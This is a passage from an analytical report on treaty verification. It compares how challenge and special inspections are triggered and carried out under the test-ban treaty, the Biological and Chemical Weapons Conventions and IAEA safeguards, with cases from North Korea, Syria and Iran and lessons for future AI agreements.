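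Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, instead proposed a simple majority in favour. The United States said it could accept that. China objected that starting an inspection was a matter of substance, which elsewhere in the treaty required a two-thirds majority. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three fifths, but the United States refused to go above a simple majority. In August 1996, after China made clear that it would not sign otherwise, the United States accepted a threshold of 30 votes from the 51 members, four more than a simple majority and four fewer than two thirds.

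FAS's *Article IV*, which reproduces an American analysis of the treaty, presents the 30-vote rule as a compromise between the red and green lights. That description fits the number of votes required but not the rule itself, because the United States gave up the stop vote entirely. It did secure a tight timetable, which gives the suspected state 72 hours to explain itself and requires inspectors to reach the country within six days of the request.

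### A treaty not yet in force

No state can use these rules yet. The test ban treaty takes effect only when all 44 listed states have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Until all 44 ratify, there is no Executive Council to receive a request and no state has a duty to admit inspectors. A preparatory commission has built most of the monitoring network and practised inspections in field exercises.

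The network is good enough that current disputes are about very small explosions. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state would have to keep the yield of an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to be 90% confident of evading the seismic stations. The nuclear-armed signatories appear to agree that the treaty bans any nuclear yield, but in 2022 the State Department reported that Russia had carried out experiments that did not meet the American interpretation of that standard.

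American accusations became more specific in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 President Trump said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing in secret. The following February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out an explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. China rejected the charge. Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory commission, said the network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. That does not refute the accusation, because a small or muffled explosion could escape detection. But decoupling is also easy to allege. Daley notes that in the earlier test-ban debates the method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about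 geology and containment. Opponents of a ban, he writes, chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat.

If the treaty had been in force, the United States would have needed 30 governments to accept a case that rested largely on its own intelligence. China had wanted the vote to filter out this kind of request. Sending inspectors would have been much easier under a rule that let inspections go ahead unless members voted to stop them, but after more than five years the short-lived traces of an explosion would have disappeared.

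The treaty also provides for consultation. A state may question another state directly, and that state must answer within 48 hours. It may also ask the Director-General for information, or go through the Council, which has 96 hours to obtain an answer and pass it on. These deadlines are not yet binding either, but signatories already receive the network's data and can talk to one another at any time. Chalmers and Wingo recommend that nuclear-armed signatories declare activities at their old test sites and invite visitors. They cite American talks with India in the mid-1990s, which helped persuade India to postpone a test, as a precedent for quiet diplomacy. A working group began drafting guidelines and template letters for consultation in 2002 but shelved the work a year later.

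### Biological weapons: consult, then complain

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, no monitoring network and no challenge inspections. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another about any problem, and since 1991 any member has been able to call a formal meeting, which must take place within 60 days. Under Article VI, a member that believes another has broken the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate.

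Members have held formal Article V meetings over two disputes. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing thrips, an insect that destroys crops, from an aircraft flying over the island. The American government replied that the pilot had released smoke to warn a Cuban airliner of his presence. It produced the flight manifest and argued that the plane's spray tanks were full of fuel. Eighty-one members attended and had a month afterwards to submit their views. Only North Korea concluded that the United States had broken the convention. The officers running the process reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. Cuba did not pursue the matter further. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that its aim was partly political and that airing the accusation was enough.

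Russia called the other meeting in 2022, over American funding of biological laboratories in Ukraine. It submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents. The United States said the documents Russia had supplied earlier, in bilateral talks, were too blurred to read. American and Ukrainian officials brought scientists and lawyers to explain the projects. Eighty-nine members attended but again reached no consensus. Eight of them, including Russia and China, then issued a statement saying that Russia's questions remained open. The United States claimed that this statement had been circulating before the meeting began.

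Russia then became the first state to bring an Article VI complaint. On 2 November 2022 the Security Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten non-permanent members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour from the Council's 15 members, so this one would have failed even if no state had a veto.

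Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation of a complaint against itself or an ally, even if the other 14 members want one. By contrast, the chemical and test-ban treaties deny the suspected state a vote on its own inspection. Tucker, whom Chalmers and Wingo cite, called the Security Council route "effectively inoperative". The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons, but it does not cover a hidden weapons programme.

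The response to the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how the veto can discourage formal complaints, although the veto is not the only explanation. The United States raised a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk with Moscow, and in 1991 both it and Britain publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. The programme did exist, but neither government called a formal Article V meeting or lodged a complaint. Instead, they negotiated reciprocal site visits with Russia in 1992. The visits produced evidence of past violations, but by 1995 the arrangement had collapsed over unanswered questions and Russian counter-accusations. A Soviet or Russian veto would have defeated a complaint, but Chalmers and Wingo also report the view that Washington had higher priorities in its relations with Moscow and did not want to endanger them.

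### The 2001 protocol

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a legally binding protocol with declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected violations. A new executive council would have dealt with concerns that consultation did not settle. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft. He argued that it would do little to help detect violators and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. The United States also worried about the protocol's effect on export controls.

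The first two objections have a common source. As Daley points out, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and its building may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors could therefore see much that the host wanted to protect and still not know whether the host had broken the rules.

The protocol's supporters answered that it did not have to catch every violator. Declarations and visits would make it harder to hide a secret programme behind a legitimate one, and hosts could use managed access to protect their secrets. Critics of the American decision added that the United States had itself pressed for the limits on visits that weakened the text it was now criticising. These replies address the concern about secrecy better than the concern about detection, because inspectors can establish less when hosts are allowed to shield more. But the American position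 left members with no visits. The United States was not the only obstacle. Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and many developing countries opposed the Western position on export controls.

Members reopened the subject in December 2022 by setting up a working group on topics including compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so any participant can block a result, and it may continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. According to Daley, the convention still had no standing verification system as of August 2026. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, found members fundamentally divided over how to handle compliance and suggested that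 states consider other tools, such as criminal law.

### Whom the filters protect

Russia's 2022 complaint is good evidence that states can misuse these procedures. If the Security Council had used the chemical convention's rule, 12 of its 15 members would have had to vote against the investigation to stop it, and only three did. With those votes, investigators would have gone to Ukraine to examine a charge that only one Council member besides Russia supported. Some of the ten members that abstained would probably have voted no if abstaining had meant letting the investigation proceed, but the nine more votes needed to stop it would have been hard to get.

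A vote that can stop an inspection may also be necessary to get a treaty at all. China would not have signed the test ban without the approval vote, and its signature has some value even while the treaty is not in force.

However, an approval vote protects any violator whose friends and neutral governments hold enough council seats. If both states in a dispute sit on the test-ban council, 20 members who abstain or vote no can keep inspectors out, even if they don't believe the suspected state is innocent. Many governments can't evaluate seismic data or foreign intelligence for themselves, and abstaining is an easy way to avoid offending a great power. The US National Academy of Sciences, quoted by Chalmers and Wingo, conceded that the council might demand so much evidence "that an OSI [on-site inspection] is never called".

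Negotiators can discourage abuse without making the accuser win a vote first. If the test-ban treaty's Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. The chemical convention relies on a high threshold for stopping an inspection and a review afterwards. If the requesting and inspected states are both on its council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it. This makes it hard for a violator's friends to block a well-founded request. But a powerful state could also push through a bad one, and the penalty would come only after inspectors had been inside.

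For any inspection right meant to reach a state with powerful allies, the evidence modestly favours a stop vote, where an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it. The support is only modest because no council has yet voted on an inspection under either rule, and because an easier vote removes only one of governments' reasons for not requesting inspections.

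## When the inspectorate asks and the state refuses: IAEA special inspections

The IAEA can request a special inspection on its own initiative, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a government to make an accusation first and the test-ban treaty would require a government to win a vote. Yet the IAEA has attempted only two special inspections, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993.

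### How a special inspection starts

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all their nuclear material. These agreements follow a single model that IAEA members negotiated in 1970 and 1971. The model allows a special inspection when the agency considers the information it has from a state, including the state's explanations and routine inspection results, inadequate for its safeguards duties. The agency need not allege that the state has broken a rule.

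In UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes how inspectors' doubts become a formal matter. Inspectors may notice a discrepancy, for example between a plant's records and what they see there. If it involves roughly enough nuclear material for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, for instance), they treat it as a possible anomaly and report it to the Director General. Satellite images of a possible undeclared plant and any restriction on inspectors' access also count as anomalies. The state then gets a chance to explain.

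If the state's explanations fail, the Director General can request access to further information or locations. The state can refuse, because the model agreement expects the two sides to agree on the extra access. The agency's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, can then declare the access "essential and urgent", which obliges the state to grant it. If the state still refuses, the agency cannot force its way in, but the Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

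Governments on the Board therefore vote only if a state resists, and by then the agency's staff have set out what is wrong. A government that suspects its neighbour can support a resolution with 20 others instead of making an accusation alone.

The IAEA still relies partly on intelligence from governments because, as Heinonen notes, detecting a secret nuclear plant usually requires intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks. This spares the state that supplies the intelligence from having to make the accusation, but it exposes the agency to the charge of working for that state. Iran made this charge in 2022, when it told the IAEA's General Conference that the allegations against it rested on false information from Israel, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2023).

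### Romania and North Korea

In May 1992 Romania's government told the IAEA that it had discovered undeclared laboratory experiments from December 1985, under Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule. The experiments involved reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Romania asked for a special inspection to verify this. In June the Director General, Hans Blix, told the Board that the former regime had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board adopted no resolution and had him report the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes" only. By September he had reported the inspection's results, and routine inspections continued as before.

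North Korea's case began in the same year. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that North Korea had done so several times and might therefore have more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two places at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. Waste from reprocessing can reveal how much plutonium a state has separated, so the agency wanted to visit both places.

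In the autumn of 1992, the IAEA gave North Korea several chances to explain. Its answers were unsatisfactory, so Blix requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused. On 25 February 1993 the Board declared the access essential and urgent. In March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but never allowed the special inspection.

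The law was the same in both cases. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on safeguards at the IAEA for 28 years, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that all comprehensive safeguards agreements are substantively identical. The two governments' interests differed. Romania's new leaders were exposing the misconduct of a regime they had replaced, so an inspection could only help them. North Korea's leaders were protecting their own programme. No special inspection has ever succeeded against a government that did not want one, but the IAEA has tried only once.

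### The request the agency did not make in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. IAEA inspectors visited the site the following year and found uranium particles. Satellite images and records of Syrian purchases also suggested that the building had been a nuclear reactor, which Syria would have had to declare. Syria then denied the agency access to the information, people and other sites it needed to settle the question.

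Heinonen left the IAEA in 2010. That November, in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, he called for an immediate special inspection of Dair Alzour and other locations that might have been connected to it. He wrote that if the building was a reactor, Syria was the first IAEA member that had signed the NPT to build a plutonium-producing reactor on that scale without reporting it.

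The agency never made the request. Heinonen attributed its reluctance partly to the wording of a Board decision. Shortly before the Romanian case, the Board had reviewed special inspections and decided that they should take place "in rare occasions only". Some members came to see them as good in theory but never needed. Heinonen thought this was a misreading. In his view, special inspections should be rare because most states cooperate, but the agency should use them whenever a state doesn't. South Korea and Libya support his point. The agency could have requested special inspections in both countries after they failed to report nuclear work, but both gave it the access and information it asked for.

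The Board's phrase is probably only part of the explanation. Syria was likely to refuse, as North Korea had, and the Board would then have had to decide how to respond. A visit would also probably have revealed less than one in 2007, because Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. These are inferences about motive, and Heinonen was not a neutral observer, because he had recently run the department he was criticising.

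The Board still found Syria in non-compliance without another visit, because failing to declare a reactor is itself a breach. In May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement and to report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

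The IAEA can often establish that a state broke the rules without a special inspection. By 2020 its Directors General had brought eight breaches of comprehensive safeguards agreements to the Board. The Board found non-compliance in four of them (Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria), and only North Korea's involved a refused special inspection. In Iraq, inspectors acting under a Security Council mandate after the 1991 Gulf War uncovered the breach. Finding out what else a state has is harder. In Syria, the agency was still calling for full cooperation on Dair Alzour more than a decade after the Board's vote.

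### From special inspection to complementary access

Iraq's hidden weapons programme persuaded IAEA members that inspectors needed more access well before a crisis. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. States that accept it tell the agency more about their nuclear activities, including research that involves no nuclear material, and agree to short-notice visits called complementary access.

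Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of such a visit, or two hours to see another building on a site they are already inspecting. On a declared nuclear site, they don't need to suspect anything. Elsewhere, they must have a question or inconsistency to resolve, but they can ask to take environmental samples at any location they specify. These samples can contain microscopic traces of nuclear material. The state may use managed access.

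Rockwood explains that the protocol was necessary because, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency could look for hidden material but had few tools for doing so apart from special inspections. The protocol gives it wider, more routine and more predictable access, so it can notice signs of secret work earlier. States that receive such visits regularly also have less reason to take one as an accusation.

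Some governments dispute this account. From 2012, Russia and some other states challenged how the agency was using its safeguards authority, and a few argued that the duty to check whether a declaration is complete comes only from the protocol. Rockwood answers that the negotiators of the original model expressly rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to the material a state had reported. She warns that the opposing view would let a state without a protocol block inquiries into hidden material. The negotiating history supports her, as do the Board's decisions on North Korea in 1993, before the protocol existed.

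The table compares complementary accesses with all the agency's field visits. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The total in the next row is the sum of the 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant design and 140 complementary accesses that Hiroshima for Global Peace reports.

| Period | All field visits | Complementary accesses | Share |
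|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,843 | 140 | 4.9% |
| 2018 | 3,011 | 183 | 6.1% |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 3,078 | 140 | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 3,136 | Included in the total | n/a |
| 2024 | More than 3,000 | Included in the total | n/a |

The last two rows are the IAEA's headline totals, which combine every kind of visit. In 2021–22 the agency made about one complementary access for every 16 inspections. Even at that rate, it made more complementary accesses in an average week than the total number of special inspections it has attempted in its history.

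The two kinds of visit are not equivalent, because a routine look at an extra building in a cooperative country is much less demanding than a search for hidden plutonium. The protocol also applies only to states that accept it. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). None of the eight states whose breaches reached the Board by 2020 had a protocol in force at the time.

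### Iran

Iran's case shows what complementary access can achieve and how a state can end it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It began provisionally applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016.

The deal added a deadline for disputes over access to undeclared places. If the IAEA asked to visit one, Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on how to settle its concerns. If they failed, a commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had seven days to advise on a solution, and any five of its eight members could decide. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The United States and its European partners held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access even if they voted together.

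Critics of the deal said that 24 days would give Iran time to remove the evidence. The agency's later experience supports both sides. Iran moved nuclear material or contaminated equipment out of a warehouse at Turquzabad in 2018, but inspectors who visited in 2019 still found uranium particles. They found more in 2020 at two other undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan. Iran had cleared a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly that the agency decided complementary access wasn't worth attempting. Traces of uranium may survive a delay of weeks, but a state with enough time and machinery can remove most of what inspectors would look for.

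These visits tested suspicions about places Iran had never declared, which is what negotiators had designed special inspections to do, but they did not settle where the uranium came from. Iran suggested that a third party had contaminated the sites as sabotage but supplied no evidence, and the agency did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. In June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran, which then began to remove 27 surveillance cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. Pressing its questions had thus led the agency to lose some of the monitoring it already had.

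By then complementary access had ended. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement remained in force, and routine inspections of declared sites continued.

The routine inspections broke down in June 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the unexplained uranium, and on the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors have still not seen the new plant.

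Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on practical steps for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. Another war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. By mid-November of that year, the inspectors' only recent visit was to the Bushehr power plant in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

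The most worrying gap in the agency's knowledge concerns the uranium Iran had enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it before the first attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Some of it may have been lost in the strikes. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but has not been able to check.

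Iran says the strikes have made safe access to the damaged plants "materially impossible". The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and bombed enrichment halls are dangerous to enter. But that danger does not explain why Iran has also failed to send updated reports on its nuclear material, since it could prepare those reports without admitting inspectors. The agency says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

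Iran also gives reasons unrelated to safety. In November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged facilities until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Days later Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. A special inspection would add little here, because Iran has already declared these sites and is refusing routine access that the agency already has the right to request.

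### What follows a refusal

In his 1961 article "After Detection, What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments negotiating arms control had concentrated on catching violations and neglected what they would do next. Someone thinking of breaking an agreement considers the likely response as well as the chance of discovery. In all these cases, a state that receives a request for access also considers the likely response, and if it expects nobody to act on a refusal, the request has little force.

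Romania's case doesn't test this argument, because Romania never refused an inspection, but North Korea's largely supports it. After North Korea refused, the Security Council urged it in May 1993 to honour its safeguards obligations but imposed no sanctions. The refusal then led to a valuable offer from the United States. In the Agreed Framework the two countries negotiated in October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme and stay in the NPT, and the United States undertook to arrange for new power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea did not have to return to full compliance until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete.

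IAEA staff monitored the freeze until the end of 2002, and it limited the programme more than inspecting two waste sites would have. But the agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only then, 13 years after the refusal.

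Earlier events in Iran are the best evidence against Iklé's pessimism. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. The sanctions did not quickly produce compliance, but they gave Iran a reason to accept the extra inspections in the 2015 deal. A report from the inspectorate can therefore have serious consequences when the permanent members of the Security Council will act together.

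The IAEA's Board waited 15 months after finding Iran in non-compliance before reporting it to the UN Security Council. It put off the decision three times in those months, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. The American ambassador said the resolution was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". But Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

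The 2015 deal was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions on Iran. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back. Drafters of AI agreements could also settle in advance what follows a refusal, but this does not guarantee access. Iran still did not open the damaged sites after the sanctions returned.

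Iklé was mainly worried that governments would do too little after they detected a violation. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, outside any procedure of the IAEA or the Security Council. Israel's attack began the day after the Board's finding, though the timing doesn't prove that the finding caused it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. Force may delay a weapons programme, but in Iran it has also made verification harder, because the agency lost its ability to track the enriched uranium.

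Refusal has also given North Korea and Iran something to trade. North Korea exchanged a freeze and a promise of later compliance for reactors. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026, two weeks after the Board's vote, Iran's president said his country was willing to submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran is now offering as a concession the access it already owes the agency under its safeguards agreement.

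## Money, travel and access after a request is made

If a government requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Executive Council does not block it, the OPCW still has to get a team to the site, and the host has to let the team in, before the evidence disappears. The convention sets deadlines for both steps, but they leave a violator several days to clean up.

### The timetable

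The table shows the slowest timetable the convention allows for a site the host has never declared. The deadlines come from *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that would escort the inspectors. The last column shows what a violator could do under those rules.

| Hours after the team lands | What the rules require | What a violator could remove |
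|---|---|---|
| −12 to 0 | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect | Anything a truck can carry, including filled shells and drums of chemicals |
| 0 to 12 | Nobody has to watch the exits yet | Anything a truck can carry |
| 12 to 36 | The host records vehicles leaving the site; the inspectors reach the perimeter by hour 36 | Anything a truck can carry, if the host falsifies its own record |
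| 36 to 108 | Inspectors watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, except private cars | Papers, disks and other small items; the host can also clean or move equipment inside the site |
| 108 to 192 | Inspectors work inside the perimeter for up to 84 hours | Papers, disks and other small items |

A violator therefore learns which site the inspectors want to see up to 48 hours before they arrive at the gates. For the second half of that time, the host monitors its own exits. According to Tucker, the OPCW had no confidence in this procedure. Large production equipment is harder to truck away than shells, but the host has up to five days after the notice to dismantle or scrub it.

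Watching the gates doesn't stop everything either. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once during a shift change. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums, so an employee could have driven away with incriminating documents.

A violator might also get more than 12 hours' warning if the request leaked from the Executive Council. Participants in the 2002 workshop therefore advised the requesting state to reveal the exact location as late as possible, though a guilty government would already know which site to clean.

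If the host has declared the site, the inspection must begin within 39 hours of the team's landing. The slowest timetable applies to undeclared sites, where a challenge inspection is most likely to be needed. A government may legitimately need the extra time to find out who owns a site, obtain a map and protect unrelated secrets. The US Defense Department regarded the full 108 hours allowed for undeclared sites as an absolute right, but others disputed this.

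In the workshop's fictional case, the host met every deadline but used all the time it had. It kept a four-person advance team at the airport until the other inspectors had arrived and its officials had examined their equipment. It admitted the team to the site exactly 108 hours after the first landing. It had also told the workers to stay at home, supposedly to make the inspectors' job easier, and then had trouble finding the keys to several buildings.

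### Getting a team to the site

The fictional case assumed that a team of 30 had six tonnes of equipment and that airlines had only ten free seats per flight for the first five days. These assumptions exposed problems that earlier trials, with about ten inspectors each, had missed. In the scenario, the team had to travel on four flights, and the last inspectors landed about a day after the first.

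The OPCW had considered buying its own aircraft and chartering planes from the UN World Food Programme, but both were too expensive. Charters can also be slow, because the crew needs visas and the flight needs clearance from the countries along its route. The OPCW had therefore concluded that commercial flights were usually the quickest and cheapest choice. To save time, participants recommended sending an advance team with enough people to watch every entrance to the site, plus one more person.

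Language was another weakness, because the OPCW employed few interpreters who knew the technical vocabulary. At a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. The convention requires a lengthy approval process before outside linguists can join a team, so the OPCW can't wait until a request arrives to hire them.

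The OPCW's budget had no separate line for challenge inspections, so paying for one would have meant cutting routine inspections. Workshop participants discussed a contingency fund as a solution. They also thought a state's decision to request an inspection should not depend on the organisation's finances, since members would have to find the money for an inspection that the convention requires.

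By 2025 the OPCW had fixed many of the problems within its own control. It kept equipment ready to leave within the convention's deadlines, and a situation centre could support teams in the field around the clock. It had created an Office of Special Missions to run all its non-routine operations. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex challenge inspection scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years' service, so it loses experienced staff, but since late 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors.

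Most of the remaining problems need action by member states. By 31 May 2025, 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised two-year visas for inspectors, or did not require visas. Another 29 had issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had not replied or had sent incomplete information. 107 members had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Only 94 had given the OPCW a clearance number for unscheduled aircraft or explained how to get one quickly. The OPCW was still asking members to agree to provide air transport at short notice. Its note does not mention interpreters or a separate fund for challenge inspections.

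Members must arrange visas, points of entry, flight clearances and radio frequencies in advance. A suspected state that hasn't done so could delay an inspection team for days without formally refusing it entry.

### Rehearsing a nuclear test inspection

An inspection under the test-ban treaty would be a much larger operation. According to the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, inspectors would have six days from a request to reach the country with an estimated 150 tonnes of equipment. That is 25 times the weight assumed in the chemical weapons workshop. The CTBTO tests its plans in full field exercises, the first of which was in Kazakhstan in 2008.

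The second exercise began in Jordan in November 2014 and lasted five weeks. According to *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015), about 200 experts took part, including 40 inspectors who searched 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea, the largest area the treaty allows. One group played the government of "Maridia", a fictional state accused of an underground test. The organisers loaded and dispatched 150 tonnes of equipment within the six days. They were less successful at simulating a full inspection, which could last 130 days. The field inspection lasted only 30, and its first phase took 10 days instead of 25.

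The total cost of the exercise is unclear. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* estimates it at $10.3 million, including equipment and services donated by nine states and the European Union. But the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) puts donations alone at $10 million. That would leave only $300,000 for everything else, so the two figures probably cover different things.

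The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits. They began with flights and visual searches, marked 29 areas of interest, and narrowed these down until they found radioactive xenon and argon in gas from the soil of an old quarry. The CTBTO's head at the time, Lassina Zerbo, concluded that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us", according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. This conclusion was too strong, because the exercise's organisers had written the scenario themselves. Chalmers and Wingo claim more narrowly that an inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons.

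The exercise also showed how much a host can slow inspectors down. The Maridian team declared part of the quarry off limits on security grounds, which the treaty allows for areas of up to four square kilometres. It threatened to bar the inspectors from another site after a pipe cap came off in one inspector's hand. When the inspectors wanted to bring in drilling machines, the Maridians said permission normally took three weeks, although the machines arrived after a few days. Xenon-133, one of the gases the inspectors were looking for, loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, so about 94% of any remaining gas would have decayed during a three-week delay. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so about two thirds of it would have survived.

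One of the scientists who designed the scenario thought the teams needed to upload and process their data faster. Rodents also chewed through the cables almost every day.

The CTBTO planned to hold its third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but it did not take place that year. The CTBTO (2025) later moved the exercise to Namibia and scheduled it for 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 participants and again about 150 tonnes of equipment. It was under way on 5 November, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Full rehearsals have therefore been six and then twelve years apart.

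Exercises are also easier than a real inspection. As *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) points out, organisers have plenty of time to choose the location. In Namibia, some of the equipment came by sea, which would usually be too slow for a six-day deadline. The organisation also depends partly on voluntary help. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records that Canada paid to ship inspection equipment to the host country of a field exercise.

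### Managed access

Once chemical inspectors reach a site, they have to negotiate with the host over what they may see, starting with the site's boundary. The inspectors bring a requested perimeter, and the host may propose a larger one that encloses all of it. A larger perimeter keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait and gives the host more places to hide things. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter becomes final.

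Inside the perimeter, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. In the United States, government escorts would stay with the inspectors at all times. In exceptional cases, a host may admit only one inspector to part of a site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach.

A host can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms or buildings at random. In the workshop's fictional case, the host let them enter five of the 15 rooms in a laboratory. If one room had contained evidence, a random choice of five would have had only a one-in-three chance of including it. Random selection works much better for similar storage bunkers. If eight of 15 bunkers held chemical shells, opening five at random would reveal some more than 99% of the time. For the laboratory, several participants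 thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then chosen five to search.

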